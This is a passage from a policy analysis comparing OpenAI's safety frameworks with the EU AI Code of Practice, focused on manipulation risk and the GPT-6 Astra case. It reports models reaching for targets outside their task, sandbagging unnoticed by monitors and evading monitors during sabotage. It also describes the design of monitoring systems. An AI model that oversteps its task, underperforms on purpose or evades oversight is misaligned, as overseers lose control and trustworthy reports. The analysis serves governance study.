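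Google DeepMind also called its manipulation level exploratory, but still published it and tested its models against it. OpenAI says it has not published a level partly because the field is immature.

The published framework therefore doesn't meet the Code's requirement of measurable tiers for all four risks. This doesn't establish a breach, because the full version might contain a tier for manipulation. If it doesn't, OpenAI would struggle to show that it follows the Code on this risk.

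OpenAI argues that many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, are best handled by measures like monitoring after release "rather than model evaluations before deployment". This makes sense for detecting a campaign, because no test before release could reveal who was going to run one. After release, an investigator could spot the pattern if forty accounts all began by chatting about the same football club and then moved on to the same rumour about a candidate.

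Monitoring can show who is misusing a model, but a company also needs testing to learn how much damage that person could do before anyone notices, and therefore how much monitoring is enough. A covert campaign that runs for a month before investigators find it will rarely matter if the model changes one vote in a thousand, but it could decide an election if the model changes one in ten.

OpenAI accepts this reasoning for cyberattacks, and it tests models for that risk before release and monitors their use afterwards. Monitoring also doesn't cover a stolen copy of the model.

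| | Persuasion in the 2023 framework | Harmful manipulation in the 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Convincing people to change their beliefs or act on them | Distorting behaviour, especially through coordinated campaigns |
| Levels | Low, medium, high and critical | None published |
| How OpenAI measures it | Compares the model with human persuaders | Still developing an approach |
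| Main safeguard | Tests before release | Monitoring after release |
| What stops a release | A high score that safeguards do not bring down to medium | A judgement that the remaining risk is unacceptable |

The last row shows the main difference. The 2023 scale was vague, but it gave each model a grade with a consequence attached. The 2026 framework says OpenAI will deploy a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable, and this rule formally applies to manipulation too. OpenAI reviews the tiers when it makes that decision for cyber offence, but it has published no tiers for manipulation, so readers cannot tell what result would lead it to hold a model back.

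In practice, OpenAI is more likely to act after monitoring finds a campaign, by which time people will already have talked to the model. OpenAI could then close the accounts involved. If the campaign was a serious incident that undermined OpenAI's reasons for accepting the risk, the company would also have to reassess the model and update its report to the AI Office.

### What it means to be in only one framework

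OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. It said the Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts of that approach to particular legal duties. This description is fair for cyber offence and for biological and chemical weapons, where OpenAI reused its own thresholds. But the Frontier Governance Framework also covers manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework leaves out.

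| Risk | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked Category | Three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research Category | Named, without specific tiers |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked Category | Three tiers |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked Category | Part of loss of control |
| Deception, sandbagging and self-replication | Research Categories | Deception and sandbagging partly covered by exploratory tiers; self-replication not named |
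| Manipulation of the public | Absent | Named, without tiers |

OpenAI has to assess the risk of manipulation and justify to the AI Office, which can question the assessment, why it considers the risk acceptable. But manipulation is only in the Frontier Governance Framework and is not a Tracked Category. OpenAI's engineers therefore have no threshold to cite for it, and a highly persuasive model does not trigger the security and safeguards that OpenAI requires at the high level.

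The opposite case is AI research that moves very fast while people remain in control. Suppose a model speeds up research as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable assistant would, but follows all instructions and never hides anything. It reaches the high threshold for self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework, which requires tighter security. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, as in the Code, faster research matters mainly because it could lead to loss of control.

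The two documents also set different thresholds for severity. The Frontier Governance Framework uses a figure of 50 deaths, while the Preparedness Framework's definition refers to thousands of deaths or grave injuries. An attack that killed 300 people would pass the first figure but not the second.

The Frontier Governance Framework is harder to change quietly than the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI promises to review it at least once a year and to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. The board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for following the Code in the EU, oversees these changes together with a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI could rewrite its approach to manipulation under these rules, but it could not remove manipulation from the document and still follow the Code. No such constraint applied when it removed persuasion from the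 Preparedness Framework.

### GPT-6 Astra under both frameworks

The first model that OpenAI rated critical in any category shows how the two documents work together. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the critical threshold, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

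OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

Experts then tested it on a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. It built an attack that took control of the browser and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

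Tier 3 for cyber offence in the Frontier Governance Framework has the same two alternative conditions as the critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, in almost the same words. A model that reaches the critical threshold should therefore also be in Tier 3, although OpenAI announced only the Preparedness rating in that post.

The same result has different consequences under each document. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a model like Astra even when only employees use it. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored every use with software, and required it to pass alignment tests before employees could use it. The Frontier Governance Framework applies mainly to OpenAI's released models. It covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around its overseers.

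For the public release, OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities and trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests with prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra does not refuse every such request, OpenAI also relies on classifiers and account monitoring.

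Astra's rating may create a problem under the Code, which requires at least one tier that a company's model has not reached. Tier 3 is the highest cyber tier in the published framework, so if Astra is in Tier 3, OpenAI needs a fourth tier. That tier could cover, for instance, a model that could attack many critical systems at once while adapting to the defenders' responses.

The case also shows how a cyber rating can partly cover loss of control. Because a model with Astra's skills could do serious damage without a malicious user, OpenAI had to protect against unauthorised actions by the model as well as misuse. It built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, with tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did.

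However, OpenAI also found that Astra, when instructed, could underperform in tests without its monitors noticing, and could sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage. This comes close to meeting half of the Tier 2 definition for loss of control, the half that requires a model to evade detection "reliably" across a variety of evaluation methods. The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for this ability. OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that Astra was reliable elsewhere.

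Neither document publishes a manipulation threshold for Astra. The strong security around its weights would come from its cyber rating, however persuasive the model was.

### The Preparedness Framework after August 2026

OpenAI announced changes to the Preparedness Framework on 18 August, between its first warning about Astra and the critical rating. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that OpenAI needed a broader approach and would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment.

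Journalists described this as a rewrite. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that most of the framework dated from December 2023, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* gave a similar account. The current categories and thresholds date from April 2025, though the basic method may date from December 2023.

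The announcement describes how OpenAI protects models, especially during training, and mentions no new risk category. OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks while it improved its controls. It also introduced monitoring that inspects a model's internal activity while the model writes and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims for the system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

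These measures could help with loss of control and cyberattacks, and a similar system now monitors Astra's use of tools after release. They would do little about a customer who asks a model to write persuasive messages, because the model would be doing what it was asked and would have no reason to hide it from OpenAI.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by the end of November 2026. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any major reinforcement learning run continues, and said OpenAI was still working on a framework for this. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, critical in cybersecurity on 5 November, so the existing levels were still in use. The previous cyber model had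 been rated high.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how the company now reviews models at each stage, from training to internal use to release. By then, OpenAI was training its most advanced models without live internet access. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed safety standards that AI companies would share.

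Until a new version appears, the Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Some reports still list others. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 10 August, included "harmful persuasion" among the framework's high-risk areas, although OpenAI's announcement three days earlier did not mention persuasion. The mistake is understandable because persuasion was in the 2023 version and OpenAI now covers manipulation in a different document with a similar name.

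## Did the Code codify industry practice or extend it?

The Code both codified industry practice and extended it. All four of its specified systemic risks had a counterpart in at least one company's safety framework before its first draft came out in November 2024. But in July 2025 none of the three companies had a threshold for manipulation, and for the other risks the Code's commitments went beyond what their frameworks contained.

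Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "practice". A company can name a risk in its framework, set a threshold for it, or test for it without promising anything. The table shows where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stood before the first draft and when the final Code came out, and what they changed afterwards.

| Entry in the Code | In a framework before November 2024 | Threshold in July 2025 | Changes after July 2025 |
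|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | All three; Google DeepMind covered only biology | All three; OpenAI's covered only biological and chemical threats | OpenAI and Anthropic listed CBRN in compliance documents; Anthropic's scaling policy dropped radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Cyber offence | OpenAI and Google DeepMind; under study at Anthropic | OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Anthropic listed it in its compliance framework and dropped it from its scaling policy |
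| Loss of control | Parts of it at all three | AI research at all three; deception at Google DeepMind, provisionally | All three set or strengthened levels for models that can hide what they are doing |
| Harmful manipulation | OpenAI only, as persuasion | None | Google DeepMind added a threshold; OpenAI and Anthropic listed it in compliance documents |

### Precedents for the four risks

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, matches the Code's list more closely than any of the companies' other documents. Its four categories roughly correspond to the Code's four risks. By July 2025 OpenAI had dropped or narrowed most of those categories, so the Code's list looks more like OpenAI's practice in 2023 than like any company's practice when the Code was published.

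That resemblance doesn't prove that the drafters copied OpenAI. They started with a list of six entries, and the AI Act's recital mentions CBRN, cyberattacks, failures of control and disinformation.

All three companies had thresholds for automated AI research when the drafters merged it into loss of control in December 2024. If the drafters had only wanted to record company practice, they would probably have kept it as a separate entry. The Code is less demanding than the companies' own frameworks on fast AI research that stays under human control.

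The drafters also kept manipulation on the list after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, which left none of the three companies with a category for it. They may have been unwilling to reopen a list they had settled in March. But they evidently didn't think a risk had to be in a current company framework to stay on the list.

The removal of discrimination is evidence that the Code codified industry practice. Discrimination was the only one of the original six entries with no counterpart in the three companies' frameworks, and the only one that the drafters removed entirely from the obligatory list. They may have removed it partly because the companies' frameworks did not cover it, although they had other possible reasons, such as the Act's focus on risks specific to the most capable models.

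Companies were often testing for a risk before they were willing to set a threshold for it. OpenAI measured persuasion on thousands of people in 2024. Anthropic left persuasion out of its policy, but it had published a study of how persuasive its models were. METR later suggested that study as a test for the Code's manipulation entry. In that sense, even the manipulation entry reflected some industry practice, but in July 2025 the companies had not committed to act on the results of such tests.

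### Matching the Code to company documents

Stelling and colleagues (2025) made the broadest search for precedents, in *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*. For each safety and security measure in the Code's third draft, they looked for related passages in the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and model cards (developers' reports on individual models). For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

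This is good evidence that the Code's procedures were familiar to the industry. It is weaker evidence that companies already followed them, because a passage can be relevant to a measure without meeting it. For example, a measure might require outside experts to test every new model. If a company reports that outside experts tested one of its models, the passage is relevant, but the company hasn't promised to do the same next time. Stelling and colleagues said they were not assessing legal compliance.

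The comparison is made measure by measure, and most of the measures concern how a company assesses and manages risk of any kind. A company could therefore have a precedent for nearly all of them without ever having considered manipulation.

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared the final Code with the frameworks of eight companies, measure by measure. It found no published framework for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Of the other five companies, only Google DeepMind addressed each of the Code's four risks, and its capability levels for manipulation and misalignment were exploratory. Meta concentrated on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological weapons, and xAI on malicious use and loss of control.

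The institute also looked at how companies search for risks not yet listed, the first of the Code's two routes for identifying risks. Meta held workshops with experts to find new catastrophic outcomes, and Google DeepMind promised to keep assessing whether there were other areas of severe risk. Anthropic's policy described no steps for finding new kinds of risk before a release, although its testing programmes could find some.

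The Future of Life Institute described the thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI as mainly qualitative, with no clear link to particular tests or scores. The exceptions were their top levels for AI research. The Code requires measurable tiers for all four risks, so both companies had to define them even for categories they had included for years.

xAI had chosen numbers. Its model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. But the institute found that xAI had not connected these figures to threat scenarios or to specific safeguards. A model that answered 40 out of 1,000 restricted questions would pass, whether those answers were harmless trivia or included the missing step in making a nerve agent.

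On the institute's account, none of the five companies had both measurable tiers and matching safeguards for its whole list of risks.

The comparison mixes frameworks published before and after the Code, so it only partly shows what industry practice was beforehand. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks dated from the spring of 2025. Meta's came out four days after the Code, xAI's in August and Google DeepMind's in September. The institute found that one company had a manipulation threshold, but in early July it would have found none.

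### The blank tier in METR's sample framework

METR's sample framework for an imaginary developer shows where a company could use existing practice to fill in the Code's requirements and where it couldn't. In the version of 13 August 2025, METR borrowed directly from the industry for CBRN. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each taken precautions because Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think might have reached the companies' biological thresholds. METR proposed that any model that scored similarly to these on the relevant tests should be treated as reaching the sample's CBRN tier, unless better evidence showed otherwise.

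For cyber offence, METR set the tier at a model that could succeed half the time at hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. It also wrote tiers for loss of control. For manipulation, it quoted the Code's definition, noted that "a measurable risk tier should be defined" and left the tier blank.

The rest of the document has the same gap. METR offered invented scenarios for cyberattacks, weapons, automated research and deceptive models, but none for manipulation. It listed ten ways to measure loss of control and two for manipulation: Anthropic's study and another on AI-generated propaganda.

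METR updated the sample on 18 November 2025 and made several of the other tiers more demanding or more precise. It added a second cyber tier for challenges that take an expert 40 hours, and raised the AI research tier from projects that take an expert 8 hours to projects that take 40. For sabotage, it added a list of warning signs, including superhuman ability in a narrow field such as persuasion.

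The manipulation tier was still blank. METR added only one safeguard, monitoring whether customers were using the model for large-scale political propaganda or other systematic manipulation. The sample therefore listed half a dozen safeguards against manipulation but did not specify how manipulative a model had to be before a company needed them.

Google DeepMind had published its manipulation level two months earlier, but METR didn't use it. METR gave no reason, but one may be that the level's definition contains no test score that another developer could adopt, unlike the biological results METR used for its CBRN tier.

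The blank for manipulation in METR's sample document suggests that the industry had no standard tier for it in 2025, since METR would probably have included one, as it did for biological weapons. Developers may still be able to write one. METR says its tiers are only examples and that developers should feel free to choose others, and OpenAI's 2023 scale, which compared models with human persuaders, could have been a starting point.

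### The case for codification

The drafters listed industry best practice as one of their influences, but they also wanted the Code to change that practice. The drafting plan in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says companies should "compete in and advance" the state of the art, and that the Code should recognise equally safe but less burdensome alternatives.

Anthropic went further when it announced in July 2025 that it intended to sign the Code. It wrote that the Code sets a baseline through mandatory frameworks that "build upon Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy". This is a fair description of the Code's method, since Anthropic published the first of the three companies' safety frameworks and the Code adopted the basic idea of setting levels in advance and adding safeguards when a model reaches them.

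The view that the Code codified industry practice is less convincing for the four risks. Anthropic's policy at the time had no threshold for cyberattacks and no commitments on manipulation, so the drafters can't have taken the whole list from it. In the same announcement, Anthropic singled out CBRN, which its policy covered well, and did not mention manipulation. It also wrote that the industry was "still developing best practices" for assessing the risks in the Code, so for some of them there was little settled practice to codify.

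Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, took a similar view at the India AI Impact Summit in 2026. According to Digital Watch's *How the EU’s GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance* (2026), he said many companies already complied with the Code's requirements on reducing risk. Signatories had been preparing for the Code for months by then, so his remark can't show what they did before the Code existed.

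The number of published frameworks supports the codification view more directly. METR found three detailed company policies in August 2024. In a later edition of its comparison, which includes the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, METR counted twelve. Many of these companies had promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework, so the Code required a document that they had already agreed to produce.

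The Code can also codify industry practice after its text is final. In several places, it requires signatories to use "state of the art" methods. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, points out in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) that neither the Code nor the Act explains what makes a method state of the art or who decides. If regulators accept whatever the leading companies do, industry practice will keep setting the standard. The Future Society argues that a wider group of experts should help determine what counts as state of the art.

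This matters most for manipulation, where few companies have published tests. A company that relied on a survey of 200 employees would have difficulty defending its assessment if Google DeepMind's experiments with 10,000 people became the accepted standard, but the same assessment might pass if most companies ran only small surveys.

### The case for extension

Two days after the Code was published, Henry Papadatos argued in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the Code was a clear advance because no company's framework comprehensively addressed all four risks. He pointed out that Anthropic's did not address manipulation and Meta's left out loss of control. Papadatos had given feedback on the Code's drafts, so he was not a detached observer, but the frameworks in force at the time support his claim.

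The Code extended industry practice most clearly on manipulation. None of the three companies had a threshold for it, and by signing, all of them committed to define measurable tiers. For loss of control, the Code brought together behaviours that the companies had divided among several categories or left out, including power-seeking and resistance to shutdown.

The range of weapons in the Code's CBRN entry was not new, since OpenAI tracked all four types in 2023. But OpenAI had narrowed its own category by July 2025, so the entry went beyond its practice at that time. The entry now also goes beyond Anthropic's scaling policy, because Anthropic has narrowed its category too. The Code's reference to accidents was new for all three companies.

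Papadatos also thought the Code changed how companies have to assess a risk they have identified. Their frameworks mostly compared a model's test results with a capability threshold, whereas the Code requires an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, but one gives access only to 1,000 customers whose identities it has checked, while the other lets anyone download the weights. A capability threshold would treat both models the same, but their estimated risks should differ.

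CSET similarly wrote that the Code "goes far beyond current industry practices". It based this partly on a report that fewer than half of the companies reviewed had done substantive testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. That evidence supports the claim better for the industry as a whole than for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three had tested for biological risks, so a rule requiring such tests could codify their practice and still be new to most other companies.

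The Code still leaves each company to decide how much risk is acceptable, as the companies' own frameworks did. Papadatos contrasted this with aviation, where the American regulator requires that catastrophic accidents occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The Code sets no comparable figure for any of its four risks.

By signing the Code, companies for the first time gave up the power to drop a risk category from their assessments. Interface, a European think tank, argues in a policy brief that the Code matters because it is tied to enforceable law, unlike the Seoul commitments or the G7's Hiroshima process. Anthropic later revised its scaling policy, which no longer covers cyberattacks or radiological and nuclear weapons, but as a signatory it still has to assess all of them.

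A signatory could leave the Code and prove compliance with the Act another way. The list of systemic risks can also change. The experts who led the drafting recommended a review about every two years, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. A company could use such a review to argue for removing manipulation, but it would have to persuade others.

### What the companies' reactions show

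Industry's complaints about the Code are weak evidence that it went beyond existing practice. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, committed the company to signing but said the Code risked "slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI", according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). He was talking about the whole Code, which also covers transparency and copyright, and did not single out any of the four risks.

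The same is true of a wider campaign for delay. Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, reported that 46 chief executives from a group calling itself the European "AI Champions" had sent a letter on 3 July 2025. They wanted a two-year delay, and Chatham House described their concerns as the complexity of the AI Act and its effect on competitiveness. A company can find a rule burdensome because of the paperwork, even if it already runs the tests that the rule requires.

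Meta's refusal to sign somewhat favors the view that the Code extended industry practice. Joel Kaplan criticized the Code for "over-reach", and Meta's framework had no category for loss of control or manipulation, so signing would have required Meta to add two of the four risks. But Kaplan also complained of legal uncertainty, so Meta might have refused even a Code that matched its framework exactly.

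According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI said within two days of the Code's publication that it would comply. OpenAI had recently stopped tracking persuasion, so this does not seem like a promise to continue existing practice.

### Whether the Code caused the later changes

By July 2026, all three companies named manipulation in some kind of framework, and all three did so after the Code was published. The timing is some evidence that the Code prompted this, but other things changed in the same period. California passed its own law on advanced AI, researchers learned more about how to measure persuasion, and the models became more capable.

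The evidence is strongest for OpenAI. Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 is the public summary of the framework that the Code requires, so OpenAI itself gives the Code as a reason for the document. California's law can't explain the document's entry on manipulation.

OpenAI's own research does not seem to be the reason either. OpenAI wrote that methods for assessing manipulation were immature, and it published no tier for manipulation. If new findings had convinced the company that the risk was serious and measurable, it would more likely have restored persuasion to its Preparedness Framework. Without the Code, manipulation would probably still be missing from OpenAI's frameworks.

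Anthropic has not said that it added manipulation because of the Code, but California's law can't explain the addition. Better research could partly explain it, since Anthropic had said in 2025 that persuasion was not understood well enough, and two large studies appeared in the first half of 2026. But Anthropic added manipulation only to its compliance framework, and its voluntary policy still has no threshold for it. This suggests that legal duties mattered more than a change of mind about the danger.

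Google DeepMind's case is much less certain. In its announcement, the company credited its own research and did not mention the Code. It also put the new level in its voluntary framework and wrote its own definition. A company that only wanted to satisfy the AI Office could have copied the Code's definition, as OpenAI largely did.

The timing is still consistent with the Code having influenced Google DeepMind. The company left manipulation out in February 2025, although two drafts of the Code had already listed it, and added it in September, after the Code became final and Google signed it. The Code may have made the work more urgent, but the company had been studying manipulation since 2024 and might have added the level anyway.

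The Code's effect is much harder to isolate for the other three risks. California's law covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade control, so a company could have listed all three in a compliance document without any European rule. Another plausible cause of the changes to the voluntary frameworks is that it was becoming harder to rule out that the models were dangerous. Anthropic reported this difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6 two weeks before it introduced a threshold for misaligned systems.

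Comparing companies that signed with companies that didn't would help, but there are too few of them. In the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison, four companies had signed the Safety and Security chapter: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Only Google DeepMind had a manipulation threshold, so signing was not enough to produce one within four months. Meta, which hadn't signed, had none. If Meta added one without signing, that would suggest that research or competition could have the same effect as the Code.

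The AI Office may already have the best evidence in the changelogs that signatories give it when they update their frameworks. A changelog could show whether a company added manipulation to its framework because of the Code, a new experiment or something its model did, but the Code does not require the company to publish it in full.
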